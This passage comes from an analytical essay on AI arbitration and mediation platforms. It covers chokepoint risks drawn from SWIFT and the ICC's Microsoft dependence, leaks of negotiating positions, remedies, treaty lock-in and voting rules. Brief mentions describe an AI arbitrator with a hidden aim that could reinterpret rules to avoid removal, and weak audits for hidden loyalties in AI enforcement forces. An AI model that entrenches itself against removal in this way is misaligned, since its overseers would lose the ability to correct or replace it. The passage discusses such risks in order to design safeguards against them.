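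*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how such advantages accumulate. New members of a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. A service often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and the busiest members learn the most. A challenger then has to offer a better product and persuade many users to move together.

Some of this applies to dispute resolution. A platform with thousands of past awards can give parties a good idea of how it will decide, and its operator can train new models on those awards, as the AAA did with its construction awards. A lawyer who recommends a well-known forum is less likely to be blamed for a bad result. Shared standards also help the leading platform, because companies that have fitted their contracts, evidence files and delegates to it have to redo that work to leave.

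However, new operators may be able to enter the market cheaply. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that copying software costs almost nothing, so the supply of AI agents should be nearly unlimited. But training the underlying models has high fixed costs. If agent companies need their own models to compete, the agent market will probably be about as concentrated as model development is now. The paper leaves open whether this will happen. Models with public weights make it less likely, because a new operator can start with one instead of training its own.

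They also note that prices could rise with the stakes if an agent performs better with more computing power. This suggests that hundreds of platforms might handle disputes over late deliveries, while only a few could offer the service rival states would want.

Whether a platform has become a chokepoint depends in large part on who supplies users' agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which users can take from one platform to another, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform provides. The platform's own agents work better with its data and take less effort to set up, but they are harder to take elsewhere and may steer users towards what benefits the platform. The platform might also refuse to deal with outside agents.

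On an open network, any delegate could deal with any other, and a new mediator would need only two willing parties. On a closed network, the owner decides which delegates and mediators may take part. Closed networks are much more likely to become chokepoints, but they may well attract users who could have chosen an open one, because they can screen out fraud and compensate users for mistakes.

The leader is considerably weaker when users accept several platforms. In the example above, if half of X's users also accept Y, Y can serve 36% of pairs instead of 4%, and the share of pairs with no common forum falls from 32% to 16%. A contract that names a substitute has a similar effect, since both sides have accepted a second forum before they need it.

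A dispute also needs far fewer participants than a payment network. A bank that leaves the network on its own can't easily reach the thousands that remain, but two companies can move their contract to a new arbitrator without asking anyone else. Dominance therefore looks less likely in AI arbitration than it was in bank messaging, unless closed networks of delegates become the norm.

### The Arbitrus founders' forecast

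Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, predict an "Arbitration State" in which companies and individuals move much of their litigation from the public courts to private AI arbitrators because the AI is faster, cheaper and more predictable. They say Arbitrus, an AI arbitrator with no human decision-maker, cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. As more of life happens on company-owned platforms, they expect company AI systems to decide more disputes under company rules.

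Two of the three have a direct financial interest in this. Gandall is chief executive of Fortuna Arbitration, the company behind Arbitrus, and McLaren is its chief technology officer. The paper describes itself as partly intellectual property, cites a patent application and tells readers to buy the product.

The evidence in the paper is much narrower than the forecast. Arbitrus decided 100 hypothetical cases, and the team found no invented material, no incomplete answers and two sources that didn't support the point they were cited for. This tested whether the written opinions were sound, not whether real parties would choose the system. The savings also depend on the dispute. In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues estimate that an efficient human arbitrator would charge $10,500 in a case worth less than $75,000, before administrative fees. A flat $10,000 fee would save little in such a case,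 although they add in the same footnote that Arbitrus could do the work for half the human's price.

They acknowledge obstacles to their vision. Courts could refuse to enforce unfair contract terms, and Congress could amend the Federal Arbitration Act. They also concede that the vision relies on markets offering people a real choice, and that anger from some consumers who lose won't make big companies change their contracts.

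Even if they are right about the courts, one AI arbitrator won't necessarily dominate the others. A law student and one colleague built Arbitrus, which suggests that competitors could do the same. The greater risk is that large companies choose the forum for their customers, as banks did with the National Arbitration Forum. Each customer could then have only one arbitrator available, even if the market had dozens.

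### Seeing what passes through and cutting users off

Farrell and Newman identify two forms of power over a network with a central hub. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to see what passes through the hub, and the "chokepoint effect" is the ability to deny others access to it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the broader idea, weaponized interdependence, as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

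A government can use this power only if it has physical or legal control over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's operator. It doesn't need to own the hub or to have planned it. Companies usually build central hubs because they are efficient, and governments discover later what they can do with them.

An AI platform would be an unusually good hub for both gathering information about its users and pressuring them. Its mediator would have information on the least each party would accept, and cutting off access could stop a negotiation or leave a breach of an agreement without a ruling.

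### How SWIFT became a tool of sanctions

SWIFT carries the messages that banks use to instruct one another to make payments. Farrell and Newman trace its origins to the 1970s, when First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a messaging system that it hoped to sell to other banks. Its competitors didn't want to depend on a rival's system, so a group of European and American banks set up SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973 to build their own. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

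SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

SWIFT had refused access to La Poste, the French post office, which also ran banking services. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network more widely. Opening the network stopped existing members from shutting out a competitor. It also brought in more institutions, which made SWIFT harder to leave and more useful to any government that could give it orders.

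An international body that fights money laundering asked for SWIFT's records in 1992. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company and that investigators should ask the banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data. SWIFT found it especially hard to refuse because it kept a complete second copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. The Treasury used the data secretly until newspapers reported the programme in 2006. European politicians protested, but most governments quietly accepted the arrangement as long as the United States shared what it learned.

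Cutting users off came later. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions relied on SWIFT. An American campaign group demanded their removal in January 2012, and in February a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT itself. In March the EU prohibited messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. SWIFT's chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". Reconnecting the banks became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks and was part of the eventual deal.

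In 2012 the United States and the EU worked together, and Farrell and Newman doubt that either could easily have done it alone. But in 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal and threatened SWIFT with sanctions again, this time against the EU's wishes. SWIFT removed important Iranian institutions and said it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. Its headquarters in Belgium did not give it enough protection from a government that could punish SWIFT and its members.

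In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks. It initially spared Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank because both handled energy payments, but Sberbank was cut off in June. Russia had started building its own messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians first discussed a cut-off. That system could replace SWIFT inside Russia, but it had few foreign users, so it was a poor substitute for the cross-border payments service that the sanctions were meant to block.

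Whether or not these sanctions were justified, cooperative ownership didn't protect users from governments, though it can protect them from an outside investor. Farrell and Newman present their cases as a first check on a theory, not as proof of it. Because they picked networks that had already become central, the cases show what governments can do with a hub, but not how often a new service becomes one.

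### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and other serious crimes, is a closer comparison than SWIFT because it is itself a tribunal. In February 2025, US President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, a few months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan.

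Court staff said that Microsoft then cancelled Khan's email address and that he had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

Microsoft disputed this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft said it had consulted the court on the decision to suspend Khan's email and had since changed its policies. Both statements can be true if Khan lost his email account while the court itself kept its service. In any case, the prosecutor of a tribunal in the Netherlands lost access to email after an order by the government of a country that isn't a member of the court.

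Khan's email was a small part of the court's dependence on American suppliers. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* reports that the prosecutor's office analysed evidence with software from a Chicago company, under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million, and stored that evidence with a Boston company. Herman von Hebel, who became the court's chief administrator in 2013, said that nobody discussed the nationality of suppliers when the court was building its digital systems.

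By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned 11 of the court's officials, but not the court itself. A supplier that broke the sanctions risked a fine of $1 million, and individuals risked up to 20 years in prison. Nobody was sure what counted as a service to a sanctioned person, so suppliers had a reason to withdraw more services than the law required. The prosecutor's office slowed down in the first few months, and the court backed up its evidence in case Microsoft stopped serving it.

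In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk. The change affects about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). A company owned by the German government maintains openDesk. The Stack reports that openDesk combines at least nine open-source programs and that its licence lets anyone use and modify it.

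An open licence means that no supplier can take the software away, but somebody still has to run it. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), a story about IT companies that feared US sanctions, reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, ended its contracts with the court in September 2026. A local supplier had stopped serving the court under the same pressure as the American ones.

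Later that month, Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reported that the court, preparing for further sanctions, had stopped using Microsoft's software. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) described the break as Microsoft's decision, so the accounts again differ on which side ended the relationship. The switch had taken about 11 months from the announcement.

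The new sanctions came in early October. Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) reports that they target the court's information technology and make its daily work much harder, partly by blocking Microsoft services. The court may therefore still have depended on some of these services after giving up the office software. Even so, it was better off than it would have been if the same order had come in early 2025, when it had no replacement under way.

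### What a leaked position is worth

A leak of confidential information may go unnoticed, unlike a cut-off from the platform. Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 and a buyer will pay up to 100. A deal creates 40 in joint gains, and a mediator that knows both limits might propose 80, which gives each side 20. If someone at the platform tells the buyer about the seller's limit, the buyer can reject 80 and offer 61. The seller still gains 1 by accepting, but the leak has moved 19 of the 40 from the seller to the buyer.

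A leak could not move the price much further than this. The effect would be smaller if the seller had another buyer, or found such a low offer suspicious and refused it. If the buyer's limit leaked too, neither side would have an advantage and the price might return to 80.

The secrets can be worth far more than the platform earns. If the platform charges 1 per deal, it earns 1,000 from 1,000 deals like this, while buyers would gain up to 19,000 from knowing the sellers' limits. An operator that sets its security budget as a share of its fees will probably spend too little. A foreign intelligence service wouldn't need to recover the cost of obtaining the secrets.

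Leaks can even make the platform look more successful. Suppose the buyer makes one final offer and knows only that the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. The buyer does best by offering 70, which the seller accepts 75% of the time.

| | Deals completed | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 75% | 22.5 | 11.25 | 33.75 |
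| Seller's limit leaks | 100% | Almost 40 | Almost 0 | 40 |

With the leak, the buyer always offers just above the seller's limit, so every deal goes through. The operator could truthfully report more agreements and larger total gains. Only a check on how the parties divide the gains would reveal the problem.

In the talks between State A and State B, protected hardware could hide each side's limits from the operator, but a host might still see who uses the mediator and how often. A dominant platform would also handle each state's talks with many other states, so anyone who could read its records could learn how a state usually bargains and when it gives in.

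### Signs that a platform has become a chokepoint

An operator or an outside authority can check five signs once a year:

| Sign | How to measure it | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agreements | Count those that name the platform, and those that name no other | Most name it alone |
| Time and cost to switch | Move a closed case to another platform and record the delay and expense | Moving takes longer than the parties could wait for a ruling |
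| Power to cut off users | List every government and supplier that could stop the service | One of them could do it alone |
| Control of the records | Try to reopen an old case without the operator's help | The parties can't |
| Trial of a substitute | Find out when another platform last decided a test case | Never, or before the last major update |

The first sign, the platform's share, is the easiest to measure and the least informative. Users may still be able to switch easily from a platform with a 90% share, while a party with no alternative depends on its platform even if that platform's share is low. The share should also be broken down by type of user, because an average can hide a group, such as small states, that depends on the platform completely.

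The time and cost of switching show how much pressure a threat to cut off a company can put on it. Suppose moving to another platform would cost the company $100,000 and take six months, and each month without an arbitrator would cost it $50,000. Being cut off would cost it $400,000, so it might make concessions worth almost that much to avoid it. If it has already paid to set up a substitute that can take over in two weeks, being cut off would cost it only about $25,000.

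An outage rarely harms both parties equally. If State B has secretly exceeded the cap, it would benefit from an outage that stopped the arbitrator from ruling, and might even arrange one. The treaty should therefore say that the cap and the duty to keep records continue during an outage, and that the substitute takes over automatically after a fixed number of days, without needing either state's consent.

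The list of who can order a cut-off has to include suppliers as well as the operator. The ICC's member states control its budget, but the sanctions worked through the companies that supplied its software and hosting. For an AI platform, the list would include the model's developer, the cloud provider, the chip maker and the banks that process its fees. It should also include governments that could punish any of these companies from abroad, as the United States threatened to do to SWIFT.

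### Which remedies would work

**Portable records** are the cheapest remedy. Each party keeps a complete copy of its agreements, submissions and awards in a format that other platforms can read. This would have spared the ICC some of its hurried backups. But records don't preserve how a particular model interprets a contract, and the Kleros experiment suggests that a different model can change who wins. The parties should therefore also keep a copy of the decision rules and, where the licence allows, the model. Each side should receive copies only of its own confidential statements to a mediator, since every extra copy increases the risk of a leak.

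**Named substitutes** are more valuable, as long as the same event can't disable both platforms. Suppose each platform has a 10% chance of being cut off during a contract. If the risks are independent, the parties lose both only 1% of the time. If the substitute fails 80% of the time when the main platform does, they lose both 8% of the time, so the substitute adds very little. ProcoliX was in a different country from Microsoft but was exposed to the same sanctions. A good substitute has a different owner, developer, host and suppliers, and as few of them as possible depend on the same government as the main platform does.

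**Split hosting** can make a cut-off less likely, but it can also create new places to spy. SWIFT's second data centre protected its records against a disaster and gave the US Treasury a way to get them. Suppose a platform runs at three sites in different countries, and each site has a 5% chance per year of a cut-off and a separate 5% chance of a break-in. If these risks are independent, the result depends on how many sites have to cooperate before the platform can run or anyone can read its secrets:

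| Sites needed | Chance of an outage | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.01% | 14% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 14% | 0.01% |

Any one site should be enough for an arbitrator, but a mediator has secrets to protect, so requiring two sites is a better compromise. State A, State B and a neutral third country could each host a site, although any two of them acting together could then read everything.

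**Promises from the supplier** are weaker. Fortune reports that Microsoft has pledged to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, but a lawsuit can take years, and the supplier may have to obey the order in the meantime. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the British MP Charlie Maynard objected that the US government has far more power over Microsoft than any customer does. At the same hearing, a Microsoft vice-president mentioned a service that can handle some kinds of work for a time while disconnected from the company's cloud. This protects customers better than a legal pledge, because the service would keep working during a lawsuit. A platform with its own computers and a copy of the model's weights could keep running even longer.

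**Rules on access** can stop a dominant platform from shutting out other companies' delegates. Shahidi and colleagues recommend that regulators require AI agents to work across platforms, but warn that established companies may shape the rules to protect themselves. SWIFT's experience suggests that a rule letting everybody join a dominant service can also increase dependence on it, so regulators should make it easy to leave as well.

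Two companies with a modest contract need only their own copies of the records and a second arbitrator named in the contract. For State A and State B, the substitute should also decide a few invented disputes every year, using the real procedure and the staff who would run it. The states should disconnect the main platform completely during one of these trials, because the substitute may rely on it for something nobody listed, such as a login service or the only readable copy of the treaty's technical annexes.

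## Keeping the platform from fixing terms and values for good

Lock-in means that nobody can, in practice, change certain rules, values or a distribution of power. It differs from dominance. State A and State B might be able to replace their arbitrator within a week but have a treaty with no way to amend it, so the new arbitrator would enforce the same terms. A platform might also be dominant without lock-in, if it handled almost every agreement in the world but each agreement expired after two years.

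A treaty called permanent can still end, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives two examples. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban a class of nuclear missiles indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking the treaty, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it. In 1994, governments replaced the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with a new agreement that kept its rules but set up the World Trade Organization to run them. Both changes were possible because governments could stop obeying the old terms or agree on new ones, but advanced AI might take away the first option.

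### How AI could make an institution last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extremely long-lived institutions possible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument has four steps:

1. **Preserve the goal.** Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the dead what they meant. An institution could instead store an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders and could judge new ones as they would have.
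2. **Carry it out faithfully.** Today's institutions rely on people, who have aims of their own. AI systems could do all the essential work, after thorough testing in simulated emergencies.
3. **Prevent drift.** An AI that keeps learning might slowly change its values. The institution could restart the original version for important decisions, give several copies the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. It could also refuse to consider any argument that unsettled them.
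4. **Resist disruption.** If most of the world's economic and military powers backed the institution, it could keep backups everywhere and watch for anyone building a rival force.

The first step relies on error correction. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong. Taking the majority digit from three copies reduces the chance of an error to about 0.03%, and using five copies reduces it to about 0.001%. As with a panel of models, the errors have to be independent, so the copies should be kept in different places so that one fire can't destroy them all.

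Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They consider the first and last steps solid but are less sure about the middle two, which assume that developers will learn to give AI systems the intended goals. They know of no decisive objection to those steps but can't rule out every source of drift.

They claim only that such a stable institution will be feasible. They don't argue that people will want one, or that it could exist as soon as AGI does. A stable institution also doesn't have to be tyrannical. It could be immune to rebellion and still let its population change the rules by voting.

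An arbitrator for two rival states would be far from having the backing of most of the world. But in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AI could enforce treaties indefinitely without a single dominant power. Each country would build its military and police AI to obey the treaty, and each would verify the other's systems. This would require much better methods for determining an AI's goals than exist now. If it worked, neither government could order its forces to ignore a ruling, so neither could leave the way the United States and Russia left the INF Treaty.

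MacAskill also describes how temporary power can become permanent, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government secures its position for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If its risk of losing power stays at 10% per period, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. An operator with a five-year mandate could follow the same path by using each term to make itself harder to replace.

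In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so lock-in would not last forever. This matters little to someone drafting a treaty, for whom 50 years with the wrong terms would be bad enough. Hanson also notes that MacAskill's own remedy for values becoming fixed through cultural competition involves a central power strong enough to stop change for a while, so safeguards against lock-in can themselves concentrate power.

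*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country could guarantee that its AI will never help it violate other states' sovereignty. Because the AI might otherwise help build a successor without that restriction, it would have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the guarantee, and each successor would have to do the same. But developers may need to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents, which this guarantee would deliberately make harder. The same method could also preserve badly chosen or malicious principles.

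### Crootof's technological-legal lock-in

A less extreme kind of lock-in doesn't require AGI. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that legal rules become harder to change when courts turn them into software. Human judges meet new situations, absorb changing social norms and eventually retire, whereas software trained on past decisions changes only if somebody updates it. Inertia, cost and lobbying can all hinder updates.

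Turning a rule into software also involves choices that most people never see. Crootof cites an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. Software from programmers told to follow the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, while software from those told to follow its intent issued an average of 1.5 for the same driving. Whichever version the authorities installed would settle what the speed limit meant.

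Human review is a weaker remedy than it seems. Reviewers usually step in when a result looks exceptional, but if society's values have shifted, the unfair result may be the usual one. Reviewers can also lose the skill and confidence to disagree with the software. Crootof therefore recommends compulsory updates and planned obsolescence, with a budget for both, and mentions law professor Eugene Volokh's proposal to replace AI judges every three years.

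Crootof writes about American courts and doesn't measure how often this happens. AI has also changed since 2019, and a current language model can consider unusual circumstances that a simple ticketing program would ignore. Still, a model the parties have frozen won't reflect new norms. Private awards generally don't bind later arbitrators, but a platform that decides 10,000 similar disputes a year in the same way has effectively made a rule.

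### Why rivals may want an agreement they can't escape

Some agreements are worthless unless they last. For example, one state won't dismantle a data centre to meet a cap if another can abandon the cap next year and keep its own data centre.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a stronger case for binding deals between great powers. In its example, two powers each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

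The example assumes that each power cares about proportional gains, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, and the deal offers 50 times that.

Waiting makes an equal deal harder to reach. If one power's chance of winning rises to 95%, it values the gamble at 10,000^0.95, or about 6,300 units, and would reject an even split. The weaker power would accept anything above about 1.6 units. The two powers are therefore most likely to agree on a fair deal while neither knows who will win, but whichever pulls ahead will later want to break it.

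The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about proportional gains. To a power that valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal. The deal will therefore attract leaders who care mainly about safety, but may not attract those who want as much as possible.

Forethought suggests several ways to make such a deal binding. The powers could grow at matching rates, so that neither could gain a decisive lead with one violation. Each could give an AI the power to impose penalties on its own government. They could also build a joint AI-controlled force to enforce the deal. Forethought is more hopeful than not that these measures would work, but is fairly unsure. A joint force would be an extremely valuable target for capture, and current audits for hidden loyalties are too weak to justify trusting it.

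### Mistakes, newcomers and changing values

An agreement that nobody can escape also preserves its mistakes. Suppose, after State A and State B agree on their cap, developers find a way to build equally capable models with a tenth as many operations. The cap would permit the models it was supposed to prevent. It could also become too strict if researchers learned to make larger models safe. In both cases, a perfectly faithful arbitrator would still enforce the old cap.

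*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the parties themselves agree later on the terms for relaxing a cap on computation. According to the paper, some signatories will probably worry about AI more than others, and a new organisation deciding alone might set conditions that are too strict or too lax. The conditions should cover whether the world is prepared for AI that escapes control, for catastrophic misuse and for catastrophic changes in society.

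Some of the people and states an agreement affects can't help write it. A third state might become a major AI power 15 years after the treaty, and a child born the year after signing might live under it for life. Crootof similarly argues that locking in a rule gives today's legislators power at the expense of later ones.

People may also sign before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought recounts that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

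Forethought distinguishes bad luck from bad reasoning. Someone whose house never burns down hasn't made a mistake by buying insurance. But a deal might deserve cancellation if a party badly misjudged it given the information available at the time. The parties could name a future AI model to decide this, or they could limit the damage by capping what anyone can commit at, say, 10% of their future resources. A cap is simpler and safer, because a cancellation clause gives whoever chooses the model power over the whole deal.

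Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a more flexible arrangement in a comment on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the Forethought paper. The parties would agree only on general principles and trust wiser people or AI systems to interpret them later. This would avoid fixing a number that soon becomes obsolete. But it would make the arbitrator much more powerful, and rival states are unlikely to accept "share fairly" without knowing who will decide what is fair.

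For State A and State B, the basic duties should last longer than the details. A state can't easily rebuild a data centre it has dismantled, so it needs a long commitment in return. The size of the cap, the definition of a training run and the choice of arbitrator can change more often. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those made in a few approved ways, such as by democratic vote.

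### When a fair deal harms outsiders

A mediator can treat its users fairly and still help them harm other people. Suppose two companies make the same product for $10 a unit, and competition keeps the price at $10. At that price, 100 customers buy one unit each. The companies ask an AI mediator to find them a better deal. It suggests that both charge $15, and at that price only 50 customers buy.

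The companies make $250 in profit and split it equally. The 50 remaining customers pay $250 more in total. If the other 50 customers' valuations of the product were spread evenly between $10 and $15, they lose another $125 of benefit by going without it. Customers therefore lose $375 so that the companies can gain $250. Yet the deal would pass every test of neutrality between the two companies, since neither is worse off, their gains are equal, and no other price would earn them more.

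States A and B could do the same by agreeing to limit their own training runs and to stop every other country from training large models at all. Letting delegates bargain directly, as Krier proposes, wouldn't solve this, because the outsiders would still be absent from the negotiations.

Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups. Conspirators normally have to risk approaching one another. A confidential mediator could reduce that risk by telling them, before anyone revealed their identity, whether enough others would join. Forethought also worries that people will have less reason to behave well if automated agreements replace the social ties that now help them cooperate.

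Forethought still favours building some of these tools, for four main reasons:

- Better coordination could prevent wars and stop AI developers from racing each other, and Forethought thinks it may be close to necessary for a safe transition to powerful AI.
- The rest of society could use the same tools to organise against cartels and coups.
- Somebody will almost certainly build them anyway, perhaps with less care.
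- Some uses, such as open group discussions, are hard to abuse.

The second reason is weaker than it looks because, in the pricing example, each company gains $125 and the average customer loses only $3.75, so the companies have a much stronger reason to organise. Forethought notes that small groups with clear interests often organise more easily. The third reason supports careful design but not necessarily building the tools sooner, and Forethought acknowledges that the balance of harms and benefits is still uncertain.

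An operator can reduce the danger by refusing certain kinds of agreement, such as price-setting between competitors, and by publishing who has made agreements and on what subjects. Outsiders also need standing, the right to bring a complaint. A customer association or a third state should be able to ask an outside authority to suspend a term that harms it, without proving what was said in private.

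Standing is useful only if the authority can get evidence. The encrypted transcript that suits two honest states wouldn't help, because two colluding companies would both refuse to provide their keys. For commercial deals, a court and a competition regulator could each hold part of a separate key and combine the parts after a formal order. The extra key creates another way for secrets to leak, so rival states would probably reject it. They could instead publish the whole treaty and keep only the negotiations secret.

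### Expiry dates and voting rules

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. An expiry date forces supporters to make their case again, but a review alone may change nothing. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements.

Review dates can also make an agreement possible. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. In the paper on early deals, Forethought argues that the review provision may have made the treaty acceptable.

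Expiry has a serious drawback for rivals. As the date approaches, each may race to strengthen its position for the next negotiation, and the agreement may collapse early. If the power with a 95% chance of winning can wait for an even split to expire, the next deal will heavily favor that power.

The voting rule matters as much as the date. Suppose an agreement has ten parties, and each independently supports a proposal with the same probability.

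| Votes needed | Each party 90% likely to support it | Each party 60% likely to support it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | Passes 35% of the time | Passes 0.6% of the time |
| Seven of ten | Passes 99% of the time | Passes 38% of the time |

If ten parties must unanimously approve an amendment and each is independently 90% likely to support it, the amendment fails 65% of the time and the old terms stay in force. If renewing the agreement also requires unanimity, an equally popular renewal fails just as often, and the agreement ends. After three renewal votes, the agreement would survive 4% of the time under unanimity and 96% of the time if seven votes were enough.

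Drafters who require unanimity for both decisions could therefore get an agreement that nobody can improve and that soon collapses. Requiring seven votes is better for both, since it lets popular proposals through and blocks most that have only lukewarm support.

The difference between the rules may be smaller in practice, because parties influence one another. If all ten always voted alike, a proposal that each had a 90% chance of supporting would pass 90% of the time under either rule. A seven-vote rule also lets seven parties burden the other three. Parties that vote against a change should therefore have the right to leave before it takes effect, and any change that burdens only some parties should need those parties' consent.

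State A and State B can't outvote each other, so every change needs both. If each is 90% likely to agree, a proposal passes 81% of the time. The important question is what happens the rest of the time, because whichever state prefers that outcome can refuse to agree and wait for it. A treaty could give each part its own term and its own fallback:

| Part of the treaty | Term | If the states can't agree |
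|---|---|---|
| The duty to have a cap and keep records | No expiry, with a review every ten years | The duty continues, but either state can leave after two years' notice |
| The size of the cap and the definition of a run | Two years | The outside authority chooses one state's final proposal, for one year at a time |
| The platform's mandate | Five years | Human arbitrators take over |

These periods are illustrative. Because the authority chooses between final proposals and will probably reject an extreme one, each state has a reason to be moderate. The right to leave is the most debatable part. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* would omit a withdrawal clause if no state of concern remained outside the agreement, partly because such clauses have been used controversially in nuclear treaties. But when two states hand enforcement to AI, a right to leave with long notice is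 a valuable last defence for either one against a mistake the other doesn't want to correct.

The AI arbitrator should have no say in its own renewal or in disputes about how to amend the treaty. Otherwise an arbitrator with a hidden aim could interpret the rules so that nobody could remove it.

### Human appeal and charter tech

Appeals to human arbitrators can correct individual awards, but they prevent lock-in only if they also lead to changes in the rules. If the arbitrators keep reversing the same kind of decision, the platform should suspend the rule behind it and review it early. To keep their skills, the arbitrators should also decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's draft. If their decisions often differed from the AI's, that would be a warning even if few parties appealed.

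AI might also find problems before the parties sign. Forethought uses the term "charter tech" for tools that help people understand how rules will work in practice. One proposed tool would read a draft constitution or treaty and model who has power, what they want and what they know. It would then forecast the results, look for ways to abuse the rules and suggest safer wording. It could, for example, warn ten parties that requiring unanimity for renewal would probably end their agreement.

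Charter tech is still a proposal, and forecasting how people will behave under new rules is much harder than calculating votes. Forethought suggests starting with online communities that change their rules often, because developers could compare the forecasts with what happened. It also proposes a library of past governance failures and simulations in which AI agents try to exploit draft rules.

A tool that finds loopholes can be used to close them or exploit them. If only State A had it, State A could propose a harmless-looking clause that would give it control of the platform in ten years. Forethought therefore wants widespread access. Both states should run the same tool on the final draft and exchange the results. Other countries should also have time to run it before the treaty takes effect, since they have the strongest reason to look for harm to outsiders.
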